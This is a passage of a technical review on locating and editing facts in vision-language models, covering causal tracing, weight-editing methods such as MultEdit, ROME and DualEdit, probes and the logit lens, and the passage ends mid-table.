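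Wide windows make weak effects visible but also make them look more concentrated. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several MLP layers together with restoring each alone and adding up the effects, and found a more pronounced peak when the layers were restored together. A researcher who reports results from only a wide window may therefore overstate how localised a fact is, so it helps to run several widths and state which layers each window covers.

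Averaging over positions can similarly blur a trace, because phrases such as "Space Needle", "Windows Media Player" and "this building" have different numbers of tokens, and the decisive token isn't always the last. For some of their other measurements, Basu and colleagues used the last token of the visual constraint, which is a sensible default for "this building", but individual traces should include every token of the phrase.

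The last choice is the measure. Take two invented questions. In one, the probability of the right answer is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.46 after restoration. In the other it is 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20. The indirect effects are 0.44 and 0.10, so the first question dominates the average, yet both restorations closed half of the gap. Dividing by the total effect gives 0.5 for both:

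$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{restored} - P_{corrupted}}{P_{clean} - P_{corrupted}}.$$

This makes questions comparable, but it becomes unstable when the corruption hardly hurt the model, since the denominator is then close to zero.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. If the corrupted run already gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.001, such a component can lower it by at most 0.001. Basu and colleagues tracked only the probability of the original answer. Their corrupted question has an obvious alternative answer, Agra, the city of the Taj Mahal, so a replication could easily report the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Agra" too.

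### From restored activations to stored facts

Even a sharp, stable peak identifies activations rather than the weights that store a fact, because a restored MLP output depends on the earlier layers of the clean run as well as its own layer's weights. Hase and colleagues describe causal tracing as an estimate of how much information about the answer a representation contains, which is different from where the model stores that information.

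Basu and colleagues' design raises a more specific worry, which they do not test. The corrupted run has lost the words "this building", but early activations from the clean run presumably still carry a lot of information about those words at their positions. Restoring these activations may simply recover the information that the question is about the picture. The photo of the Space Needle is still intact at the image positions, so later layers could then identify the building and retrieve its city as usual. In that case, "Seattle" would return even if layers 1–4 held nothing about Seattle.

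Some evidence makes this plausible. In GPT-2, Zhang and Nanda found large effects in the first three layers and set them aside, because the first MLP strongly influences the output whatever the task. LLaVA's peak is in nearly the same layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) also cites patching experiments in which image tokens went on influencing LLaVA-1.5-7B until the middle layers. If those tokens are still supplying the building's identity at that point, layers 1–4 can't do all of the retrieval.

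Evidence from speech supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to models that receive the subject's name as speech and reports the largest MLP effects in the middle layers of the language backbone. Evidently, input from another modality doesn't always move the peak to the first few layers.

The trace of Vicuna is the best reason to doubt the explanation. Basu and colleagues used the same method on it, and restoring the wording should help there too, yet the effects appeared in layers 4–7. However, the difference between the models could come from the phrases. A model has to assemble the name "Space Needle" from several tokens before it can look anything up, while "this building" mostly refers to the picture, and one early layer may be enough for that.

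A fairly simple control would help to decide. We could run the model on a photo of the Eiffel Tower with the question "Which city is this building located in?", save the MLP outputs in layers 1–4 at the words "this building", and copy them into the corrupted run, which has the photo of the Space Needle and the question about the Taj Mahal. If the patch restores only the wording, the model should answer "Seattle", based on the Space Needle photo, but if the patch carries a retrieved fact, the answer should move towards "Paris".

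An answer of "Paris" would leave open whether layers 1–4 store the fact, since the patch might contain only the tower's identity and a later layer might do the lookup. But an answer of "Seattle" would count strongly against storage in layers 1–4, because the copied activations came from a run in which Seattle was never the answer. Another check is to ask about something visible, such as the colour of the building. That question needs no stored fact, so if the same early peak appears, it is probably not a sign of retrieval.

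### Tracing objects in the picture

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) returned to noise in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, adding it to the pixels of the whole image and leaving the question intact. They used 500 photos from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and asked a yes-or-no question about whether the photo contained a particular object, which was always present. They then restored the attention output, the MLP output or the full vector at one layer for all tokens in a category, and computed recovery with the formula above. The seven categories included the image tokens on the object, the image tokens before and after it, the words that name it, and the last position.

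This worked in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, so noise doesn't always fail in VLMs. The two experiments may have had different results because Li and colleagues left the text intact, restored many tokens together and asked a question with only two likely answers.

Attention effects were strongest at the last position in the middle layers. In LLaVA, the last position also began to attend much more to the object's image tokens and name around layer 15. The MLPs mattered first at the object's image tokens in early layers, then at its name in middle layers, and finally at the last position in deep layers.

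Li and colleagues describe this as the "storage and transfer" of object representations, but answering "Is there a dog in the image?" doesn't require a stored fact about a particular dog. They traced information present in the activations, so their result neither supports nor contradicts Basu and colleagues' finding about layers 1–4.

The questions may also be biased, because the right answer was always "yes". A component that makes the model more inclined to say yes would get a high score even if it had nothing to do with seeing the object. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* raises this concern about yes/no questions and suggests also testing on matched pairs of images and captions.

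Li and colleagues also checked the location by taking the attention and MLP outputs with the highest recovery at the last position and adding them again in later layers to strengthen the signal. On the hardest part of the POPE benchmark, this raised LLaVA's accuracy from 79.0% to 85.2%. Accuracy was 78.5% when they confined the method to the first ten layers and 80.4% when they confined it to the last ten, so the middle layers seem to matter for this task. The exact recovery values matter less, since accuracy was still 84.4% when they stopped scaling each addition by its recovery.

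All of these experiments study the backbone. *Where To Look?* (2026) extends causal tracing to the vision encoder and tests whether the most influential image tokens are on the parts of the picture the question is about. Changing the words of the question can't test this, because the encoder doesn't take the question as input.

### Faster methods and single neurons

A full trace is slow. With 32 layers and a 20-token question, restoring every layer at every question token takes 640 runs for one component. If the experimenter corrupts the image and wants to restore each of its 576 tokens separately as well, the number rises to about 19,000. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, consider this too expensive for choosing layers separately for each fact, and they replace it with a single run. At the last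 token of the prompt, they use the model's output layer to read the probability of a target answer $y$ just before and just after each MLP:

$$c_l = \log P_{after}^{(l)}(y) - \log P_{before}^{(l)}(y).$$

They edit the layers with the largest $c_l$. This score comes from the logit lens rather than an intervention, so a high value shows that the MLP's output points towards the answer, but not that the answer depends on that output. Because the method uses only the last position, it would miss a lookup at the word "building".

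Two more choices make the scores a poor guide to where an existing fact is stored, although the scores may still be fine for editing. First, the method targets the new answer, so to change "Seattle" to "Portland" it would pick the MLPs that already push most towards "Portland". Second, it searches only the second half of the layers, so in a 32-layer model it could never select layers 1–4, even if the fact were stored there. Gu and colleagues justify this restriction with Li and colleagues' results on recognising objects.

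Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that store facts. In the key-value view of an MLP, a neuron is one key with its value, so linking a fact to a neuron is a much more specific claim than linking it to a layer. Dai and colleagues proposed "knowledge neurons" in text models and, as Hase and colleagues describe, tested them by raising or lowering their activations to see whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. This test is causal, but it still intervenes on activations. The approach also assumes that a fact has its own neurons, whereas Meng and colleagues think of facts as overlapping patterns across a whole matrix.

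*Too Late to Recall* mentions work by Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) on multimodal neurons in transformers trained only on text. These neurons are relevant to how a text-only backbone can use visual input. But a neuron that responds to both a photo of the Space Needle and its name would be evidence of a shared representation of the tower, and the fact that the tower is in Seattle could be stored elsewhere.

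The peak at layers 1–4 was found in LLaVA-7B, and multimodal Phi-2 showed similar early effects. None of these studies repeats the trace of stored facts on a newer VLM such as Qwen3-VL or Gemma 4. Li and colleagues report traces only for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. Gu and colleagues used newer models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, but with the single-run score. The layer numbers may not carry over to newer models, because recall seems to depend more on early attention in Qwen-based language models, and Qwen3-VL's extra image features enter close to where LLaVA's peak was.

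## Testing a storage claim by editing weights

Causal tracing in LLaVA points to the MLPs in layers 1–4, but it changes only activations, not weights. A more direct test of a storage claim is to change the weights in one of those layers and check whether the answer changes. Basu and colleagues did this with MultEdit, a method that rewrites one weight matrix so that a VLM gives a chosen answer to a question about a photo.

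### How MultEdit works

MultEdit changes the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, which it treats as a memory that maps keys to values. Suppose LLaVA sees the Space Needle and wrongly answers "Portland". The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on the photo and the question, and save the vector $k$ that enters $W$ at the last token of "this building".
2. Find a better value. The matrix normally outputs $Wk$ at that token. Replace this output with a free vector $z$ and adjust it by gradient descent, without changing any weights, until the model is likely to answer "Seattle":

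$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; -\log P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{photo}, \text{question}, z).$$

3. Find a new matrix that turns the key into the new value:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \; \| W k - z^* \|^2 + \lambda \, \| W - W_0 \|^2.$$

The second term is a penalty for moving far from the old weights $W_0$. It protects the other facts that depend on the same matrix. Basu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 after a grid search. The last step needs no training, because the problem has an exact solution that a CPU can compute:

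$$W^* = (\lambda W_0 + z^* k^T)(\lambda I + k k^T)^{-1}.$$

With a single key, this simplifies to

$$W^* = W_0 + \frac{(z^* - W_0 k)\, k^T}{\lambda + k^T k}.$$

The simplified form shows what happens to other inputs. If another photo or question produces the key $k'$, the edit changes the matrix's output by

$$(z^* - W_0 k)\,\frac{k^T k'}{\lambda + k^T k}.$$

The edit therefore pushes every input towards "Seattle", in proportion to how similar the input's key is to the edited question's key. In an invented example where all keys have length one, the edited question gets 99% of the full push, a question whose key has a similarity of 0.8 gets 79%, and one with a similarity of 0.1 gets 10%.

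The effect of the edit depends largely on what the key represents. If it mostly represents the Space Needle, the edit behaves like a change to a fact about the Space Needle. If the key in such an early layer mostly represents the words "this building", the model may start to answer "Seattle" for every building. ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues developed for text models, also uses statistics about the keys of many other subjects when it edits a fact. MultEdit's penalty does not use these statistics and treats every direction of change alike.

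The value is also loosely constrained, because gradient descent can return any vector that produces the right answer, even one the model would never use to represent Seattle.

### What the edits achieved

Basu and colleagues tested MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people, brands and companies. Editing a single early layer raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82. The probability was 0.76 when a language model had paraphrased the question, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. For questions about rare landmarks, such as which country an island is in, the probabilities after the edit were 0.83 with the original wording and 0.79 with paraphrases, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.4%. MultEdit did better than two kinds of fine-tuning on every measure for the questions about well-known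 subjects, and for the landmarks it reduced accuracy on unrelated questions less than they did.

Editing early layers worked better than editing middle or late ones, as expected from the tracing results. Among the early layers, layer 2 gave the best results. But edits to middle and late layers still worked to a considerable extent.

These are good results for a method of correcting answers, but the experiment has some gaps as a test of where LLaVA stores facts. The main one is that LLaVA got all of the common questions wrong before the edit. In some cases it may have stored a wrong city, but in others it may have had no relevant fact to locate, or may not have recognised the building. The edits show that changing layer 2 can make LLaVA produce the right answer. Starting with questions the model answers correctly would better test whether layer 2 already held a fact.

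The generalisation test also changed only the wording of the question, so it doesn't show whether the edit would work on another photo of the same building. The unrelated questions came from other datasets and covered general knowledge and film directors. A harder test would ask the same question about a photo of a different building, because that input's key is likely to be much closer to the edited one.

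### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

If an edit works because it changes the weights that store a fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on their 652 facts from GPT-J, which has 28 layers.

For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They then used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one, in a separate edit at each of nine layers, and measured success with a rewrite score:

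$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{after}(\text{new answer}) - P_{before}(\text{new answer})}{1 - P_{before}(\text{new answer})}.$$

A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability of the new answer as far as it could go.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with larger tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

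The 94.7% figure probably reflects mainly the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer tested, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer. It also means that little variation was left for tracing to explain. But the link between tracing and editing was still weak in two tests that left much more variation to explain. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME, the choice of layer explained 75.6% of the variation and tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. When they scored ROME on paraphrased prompts, the layer explained 27.9% and tracing added 2.4 points.

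They then tried to make the editing task more like tracing. The table gives the largest gain across four editing methods from adding tracing to the regression. The methods are ROME, a related method that spreads its update over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

| Editing task | What the edit should do | Largest gain from tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Replace the true answer with a false one | 0.2 |
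| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Fact forcing is the editing task closest to causal tracing, since both try to recover the right answer from a noisy input. Even so, the choice of layer explained far more of the variation in editing success than the tracing effect did. The result for erasure is perhaps more surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to remove it.

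The main finding also held in GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, with a wider tracing window, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. They also tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are spread over so many layers that almost any edit hits part of them. For these facts, tracing still added only 0.2 points for ROME.

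### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Because the layers' outputs add up, a strong enough push towards "Portland" from one layer can outweigh the support for "Seattle" from several others. This can happen whether the edited layer comes before or after the layers that normally supply the fact.

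The search for $z^*$ in MultEdit makes this easy to believe, because it looks for an output that changes the answer, and such an output may exist in any layer that still has enough influence on the answer. But Hase and colleagues present overriding as a hypothesis, and they point out a difficulty with it. Changing the order of a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect the layer where information enters to matter. They did not test why it matters so little here.

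They conclude more broadly that finding which activations carry information about the answer is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will best alter the model's output. Tracing can solve the first problem and still be little help with the second. It has been useful in other ways, for example by identifying the last token of the subject's name, which is on average a better place for ROME to edit than other tokens.

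Which layers are best to edit also depends on the measure. An edit meant to change an island's country might also make the model describe the island as a university campus. Hase and colleagues tested for such damage by measuring how much an edit changed the model's general descriptions of the subject. Edits to later layers generally did better on this measure, although edits to earlier layers did better on most of the others. Including this measure in the average shifted the best overall layers towards the middle of the model.

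The study's conclusions can reasonably be questioned. It covers two text models, neither larger than 6 billion parameters, and short English prompts about simple relations. Both of its methods for locating facts also measure the effect on the final answer, so neither separates the lookup from the steps that carry its result. A method that isolated the lookup might guide editing better, particularly for edits that must hold up under new wordings and follow-up questions, and the results for GPT-J don't rule this out.

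### Choosing layers in a vision-language model

Basu and colleagues cite this study and note that their own edits also worked outside the layers that tracing identified. However, they compare averages over many questions, which can't show whether tracing predicts editing success for individual facts. Suppose layer 2 is the easiest layer to edit for every fact, and most facts have their tracing peak in layers 1–4. The averages would agree, even if facts with peaks elsewhere were just as easy to edit in layer 2.

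Gu and colleagues trained a network to produce weight updates and also compared average scores for three ways of choosing which layers to update. The scores below include related questions, whose answers should follow from the edit, and unrelated questions about the same photo, whose answers should stay the same.

| How they chose the layers | Edit succeeds | Related questions | Unrelated questions, same photo |
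|---|---|---|---|
| Last three layers | 94.8% | 70.9% | 19.8% |
| Causal tracing | 95.2% | 75.0% | 17.4% |
| Their single-run score, separately for each input | 96.0% | 76.3% | 19.7% |

(The caption says that the model is Gemma 3, but the first row is identical to the results for InternVL3.5 elsewhere in the paper, so the model is probably InternVL3.5.)

Editing the layers chosen by tracing scored about four points higher on related questions than editing the last three layers, and slightly lower on unrelated ones. This is modest evidence that tracing can help choose which layers to edit in a VLM. Layers chosen by the single-run score did a little better than those chosen by tracing on both kinds of question, but that score targets the new answer, so its success is little evidence of where the old fact was stored.

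Neither of these comparisons repeats the per-fact test on a VLM, though a repeat would be fairly simple to design. A researcher would take photo questions that the model answers correctly, trace each one, edit the weights for each one separately at many layers, and check whether a question's own tracing effects predict its edit success once the regression accounts for the layer. They should score each edit on the photo used for the edit, other photos of the same building, and photos of different buildings. The main obstacle is time. Gu and colleagues report that causal tracing took about 571 seconds per example in their setup, so 652 examples would take a little over four days before any editing.

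In *DualEdit*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited text and image features in separate layers. They found that in LLaVA-1.5, noise in the text features and noise in the image features had their largest effects at different depths. They therefore inserted a small trainable module, called an adapter, for the text features at layer 16 and another for the image features at layer 19, choosing these layers because edits worked best there. A gate compares the last token's vector with the one from the edited example and turns the adapters on only when the two are similar enough.

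On a set of visual questions, DualEdit succeeded on 96.9% of edits in LLaVA and preserved 99.6% of answers to unrelated questions about images. In BLIP2-OPT, another VLM, editing only the text features succeeded in 97.8% of cases, editing only the image features in 95.9%, and editing both in 98.3%. On image captions, editing only the image features succeeded more often than editing only the text features (94.0% versus 82.6%), so the more useful kind of feature to edit depends on the task.

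DualEdit doesn't change the original weights, so its best layers are not evidence of where the model stored anything. An adapter at layer 16 can supply "Seattle" even if no weight in that layer stored anything about the Space Needle. The method also worked at many depths. Without the gate, edits in BLIP2-OPT succeeded 93.5% of the time with adapters in layers 1 and 2, 98.0% with both in layer 10, and 98.3% in layers 16 and 19. Success fell to 55.0% in layer 30. This pattern resembles the one for ROME in GPT-J, where edits worked in nearly every layer except those at the end. MultEdit, by contrast, worked best in layer 2. The models and methods differ, but it would be hard to treat both DualEdit's and MultEdit's results as evidence of where information is stored.

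The gate creates another problem for using such an edit to test location. DualEdit preserved 99.9% of the unrelated answers about images in BLIP2-OPT with the gate but only 72.0% without it, while the success rate stayed the same. Gu and colleagues use a similar gate, which sends questions that seem unrelated through the original weights. When a gated edit leaves other answers intact, this mostly shows that the gate separates related questions from unrelated ones, not that the fact was stored in its own place in the model.

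### A new identity or a new fact?

An edit to a VLM can also change the wrong kind of knowledge. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes image-entity knowledge, which links what is in a photo to an entity (the tower in the photo is the Space Needle), from entity-entity knowledge, which links entities to each other (the Space Needle is in Seattle).

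Many editing benchmarks test edits to how a model identifies the subject of a photo. For example, an editor makes the model answer "Donald Trump" when asked to name the person in a photo it previously identified as Joe Biden. If the edit changed only how the model identifies the photo, its answers to questions without a photo should stay the same. But when Wu and colleagues asked edited models for Biden's full name, with no photo, the models often answered "Donald Trump".

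They also asked questions that require both kinds of knowledge, such as which university the person in the photo attended. The answers show whether the model still treats the photo as the old person or now treats it as the new one. The table shows their results for LLaVA. MEND is an editing method that trains a separate network to turn gradients into weight updates.

| Edit | Gives the new name for the photo | Gives the new name for the old person in text | Answers with the old person's facts | Answers with the new person's facts |
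|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 26.1% | 92.2% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning, deep layers | 99.4% | 99.1% | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Fine-tuning, shallow layers | 99.5% | 45.1% | 68.8% | 53.4% |
| Fine-tuning, visual part | 99.9% | 26.1% | 51.2% | 54.6% |
| MEND, deep layers | 99.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 38.8% |
| MEND, shallow layers | 98.6% | 59.7% | 92.6% | 43.9% |

(The unedited model scores well above zero in every column, so the changes are more informative than the percentages themselves.)

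All five edits succeed by the usual measure, shown in the first column of results, but the results in the other columns are much weaker. After MEND edits to deep layers, LLaVA gave the new name almost every time but answered questions about the person's life as it had before. Wu and colleagues conclude that it still identifies the photo as Biden and has learned to call Biden "Trump".

When they fine-tuned LLaVA one layer at a time, the confusion stayed fairly low in the first layers and rose steeply from the middle of the model. In their explanation, the shallow layers identify the entity in a photo and later layers retrieve facts about it, so a late edit can only change the model's output about an entity it has already identified.

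This result fits the idea that location matters to editing. A rough account of which stage happens where predicted an edit's side effects, even though deep and shallow edits were about equally good at producing the new name. However, a simpler explanation for part of the result is that edits to deep layers may just teach the model to produce a particular name whatever the input. Fine-tuning deep layers also preserved fewer answers to unrelated text questions than fine-tuning shallow ones (59.3% against 80.5%), so some of the confusion could be general damage.

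Confusion can also rise without any damage to the weights. It reached 66.9% with a method that only adds examples to the prompt. Editing the visual part scored low because it leaves the language backbone unchanged, so answers to text questions can't change. That edit still damaged answers about similar-looking images of other entities, preserving only 18.8% of them.

Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, found a related problem with edits that teach a model something true. They chose concepts that VLMs had failed to recognise in photos, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument. Editing methods reliably taught the models to name the concept, but the edited models were poor at answering questions about the concept's background from the photo and at describing its appearance from text alone. These edits supplied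 correct labels, so the failures can't have been caused by the contradictions that arise from labelling a photo of Biden "Trump".

Even by the standard measures, many edits succeed only partly when scored individually. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, studied edits to LLaVA-1.5 that succeeded on the original question. Only 62.2% also carried over to other versions of the question or image without disturbing unrelated answers. Of the rest, 28.6% failed to carry over, 7.2% affected unrelated answers, and 2.0% did both. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which were 0.8 for carrying over and 0.95 for preserving unrelated answers.

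### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that changing certain weights in a certain way is enough to change the answers the experimenter tested. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to correct a model. But the edit doesn't show that those weights stored the old fact, or that they were the only ones that did.

It doesn't even show what kind of change the edit made. Suppose a model correctly answers "Seattle" for the Space Needle, and an edit makes it answer "Portland". The edit may have changed the link between the tower and its city. It may have made the model mistake the tower for a building in Portland. Or it may have attached "Portland" to the words "this building". A few more questions can help to distinguish these possibilities:

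| Question after the edit | The link to the city changed | The tower's identity changed | "Portland" is attached to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo: "Which city is this building located in?" | Portland | Portland | Portland |
| No photo: "Which city is the Space Needle in?" | Portland | Seattle | Seattle |
| Original photo: "What is this building called?" | Space Needle | A building in Portland | Space Needle |
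| Photo of the Eiffel Tower: "Which city is this building located in?" | Paris | Paris | Portland |

These patterns are idealised, and a real edit may produce a mixture. The result for the question without a photo is the hardest to interpret. If the model retrieves the city from different weights when it reads the tower's name, an edit could change the answer for photos but leave the text-only answer as "Seattle". The experimenter would then have evidence about only one copy of the fact. Testing other photos of the Space Needle would also help show whether the edit depends on details of the original one.

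An edit that passes these tests has probably changed the right association, but the new association could still be overriding an old one that is intact in another layer. Edits to a particular fact support a claim about its location only if they work better in the layers where tracing finds the fact than in other layers, including layers that are equally easy to edit on average. Edits in GPT-J did not meet this condition.

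Erasing the fact seems like a more direct test, since a model that has lost the link should no longer answer "Seattle". An edit can also make that answer less likely by adding something that suppresses it, while leaving whatever produced it in place. If the answer comes back when the question is reworded or the photo shows the tower from another side, the edit probably only suppressed the fact. If it never comes back, the claim is stronger, but the edited weights might still have been a step on the way to the answer rather than the place where the model stored the fact.

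## Checking whether visual information is present and whether it is used

Editing a model's weights tests what information they store, but the identity of the building in a particular photo is present only in the activations. If LLaVA names the wrong city for the building, it may never have identified the building, or it may have identified it but not used that information in its answer. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs one experiment that reads the activations and another that changes them.

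### Training a probe

To check with a probe whether LLaVA has identified the building by layer 15, a researcher could run the model on a few thousand photos of buildings, save the vector $h$ at the same position and layer each time, and train a small classifier to name the building. The simplest kind is linear:

$$P(\text{building} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, and the VLM itself stays fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new photos.

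The main danger is that the probe learns the task instead of reading the answer from the activations. Suppose its labels are cities instead of buildings. The activations may contain only the building's identity, but the probe can learn from its labels that the Space Needle goes with Seattle. It would then succeed on new photos of the Space Needle even if LLaVA had never retrieved the city. Keeping whole buildings out of the training set, instead of just some photos of each, prevents this. Another check is to assign each building a random city and retrain the probe. If it does about as well with the random labels, it is probably learning the pairs itself.

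A probe can also pick up surface patterns in the input that almost any network would preserve. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) checked for this by retraining its probes on activations from a language model with random weights. These probes did much worse than the ones for trained models, so the trained models' activations contained more than surface patterns.

### Reading activations as words

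The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix $W_U$ to an activation from an earlier layer, usually after the final normalisation step:

$$P_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_U \, h_i^{(l)}\right).$$

If "tower" gets the highest probability at an image token on the Space Needle, the vector there points towards that word.

The lens can't learn the task because nothing is trained. But it can miss information that isn't aligned with words, and the output matrix was trained only to decode the last layer. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the lens underrates image tokens in early layers for this reason. The lens can also produce misleading words. In one of the paper's examples, it decoded a token on a random squiggle as "legs". It therefore helps to check how often "tower" appears at the same positions when the photo contains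 no tower.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to LLaVA-1.5's image tokens. They used 170 photos with large objects and chose the best layer for each photo. In that layer, the object's name was the top-ranked word for an average of 23.7% of the tokens on the object. The best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33, so the match appeared fairly late. Some tokens gave more specific results, such as one on a patterned sweater that gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond".

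This is a little surprising, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position. The effect was weaker in Qwen2-VL-2B, where only 6.5% of object tokens matched. The tokens that didn't match may still hold information about the object in a form the lens can't decode.

### Removing the tokens

In a separate experiment, Neo and colleagues replaced some of the image tokens entering the first layer of LLaVA's backbone with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. They used 4,318 photos with small objects and asked LLaVA for a description or a yes/no answer about whether the object was present. For another 100 photos, they wrote questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows the percentage of initially correct identifications that became wrong.

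| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| On the object and immediately around it | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| With the highest attribution scores | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

(The average numbers of tokens are for descriptions and yes/no questions. The attribution scores estimate, from gradients, how much each token contributes to a "yes".)

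The paper's headline result, a drop of over 70%, therefore requires removing the neighbouring tokens too. This makes sense if the image encoder spreads information about an object into nearby patches. The comparison with random tokens is strong evidence that the information is concentrated around the object. However, Neo and colleagues kept only photos where LLaVA stopped naming the object once noise covered it. The results show where the information is when LLaVA depends on seeing the object, but not how often it does.

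The reading and the removal also test different states of the model. The lens finds words at image tokens around layer 26, while the removal takes away everything those tokens carry before layer 1. LLaVA might need the object's tokens early on and never use the word-like version that appears later. To test that version, an experimenter would have to leave the early layers alone and replace the tokens' activations at around layer 26. (Neo and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment gives some evidence about when the model reads these tokens.)

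The two methods gave conflicting results for some photos. The lens showed number words at background tokens, possibly a count of the objects, but replacing those tokens didn't change LLaVA's description. The number words still appeared at the same positions afterwards. They may be a by-product of the backbone's processing that has no effect on the answer.

### An ostrich with three legs

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studied a failure in which the model gives a wrong answer even though the correct one is often readable. The study used pairs of images from VLMBias, a benchmark of familiar things with unfamiliar details. One pair shows an ordinary ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three, and the question is how many legs the animal has.

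Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of 197 questions correctly with the normal images and only 6 with the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. Rewording the question as a command made little difference, since the model still kept its answer in 120 of 132 cases.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe for each layer to read a count from 1 to 9 at the last position, using a separate set of counting photos that the model had answered correctly. When the model gave the familiar count for an edited image, a probe in some intermediate layer often assigned the true count a probability above 50% before the familiar count took over in later layers. This happened in 49.8% of these failures in the 3B model and 62.5% in the 7B version, counting only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out photos.

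This is decent evidence that the information is present, although probing many layers makes it more likely that some probes favour the right number by accident. It would help to know how often the same probes predict "three" for the normal ostrich. If the reading is right, some information about the third leg had already reached the position where the model predicts the answer.

The next step was to compare the two images in each pair. Let $s_l$ be the probe's logit for the true count in the edited image minus its logit for the familiar count at layer $l$, and let $t$ be the same difference in the model's own output. The edit changes them by

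$$u_l = s_l^{edited} - s_l^{normal}, \qquad M = t^{edited} - t^{normal}.$$

If the model uses what the probe reads, pairs with a larger $u_l$ should also have a larger $M$. In the 3B model, which has 36 layers (numbered from 0), an increase of one standard deviation in $u_l$ went with an increase in $M$ of only 0.123 in layers 12–23, compared with 0.876 in layers 24–35.

In the 7B model and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the relationship also became positive and stayed positive only in later layers, starting 59% and 77% of the way through, respectively, compared with 71% for the 3B model. The weak relationship in the middle layers is more informative than the relationship at the very end, some of which is unavoidable because the output is computed directly from the last layer's vector.

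### Swapping the state at the last position

Since these results are still correlations, Zhou and colleagues also intervened in the 3B model. They ran it on the normal image and replaced the vector at the last position, one layer at a time, with the vector from the edited image. Swaps in layers 4–10 had almost no effect on $t$. The average effect was 0.067 after layer 26 and 0.223 after layer 27, and nearly all of that increase came from layer 27's attention step. The effect reached 0.301 after the final layer.

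These effects are small. Only the final vector at the last position determines the next token, so swapping that vector after the final layer exactly reproduces the output for the edited image. The whole edit therefore shifts the output by 0.301 logits on average. This multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by about 1.35, which is rarely enough to change the answer. Swapping the last position's vector after layer 26 produced about a fifth of the shift, and swapping it after layer 27 produced about three-quarters.

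Earlier swaps may have a weak effect because the image tokens still show the normal ostrich, and the last position can keep attending to them. Later layers might then read "two legs" from the image again and override the new state, so the weak effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the earlier evidence. The jump at an attention step also fits the simpler explanation that the last position doesn't collect usable evidence about the count until layer 27. Swapping the image tokens as well would help distinguish these explanations.

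Zhou and colleagues also trained a copy of the 3B model on VLMBias pairs, which raised its accuracy on the analysed examples from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then copied layers from the trained model into the original. Replacing only the middle layers raised the original's accuracy to 24.3%, so the late layers are probably not the whole problem. They treat this result as coarse because layers from two different models may not work well together.

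### What survives a blurred picture

Zhou and colleagues also tested the three models on twelve ordinary benchmarks. They blurred each image at seven increasing levels, until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level. This excludes answers that change and later return to the original by chance.

| Averaged over twelve benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
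|---|---|---|---|
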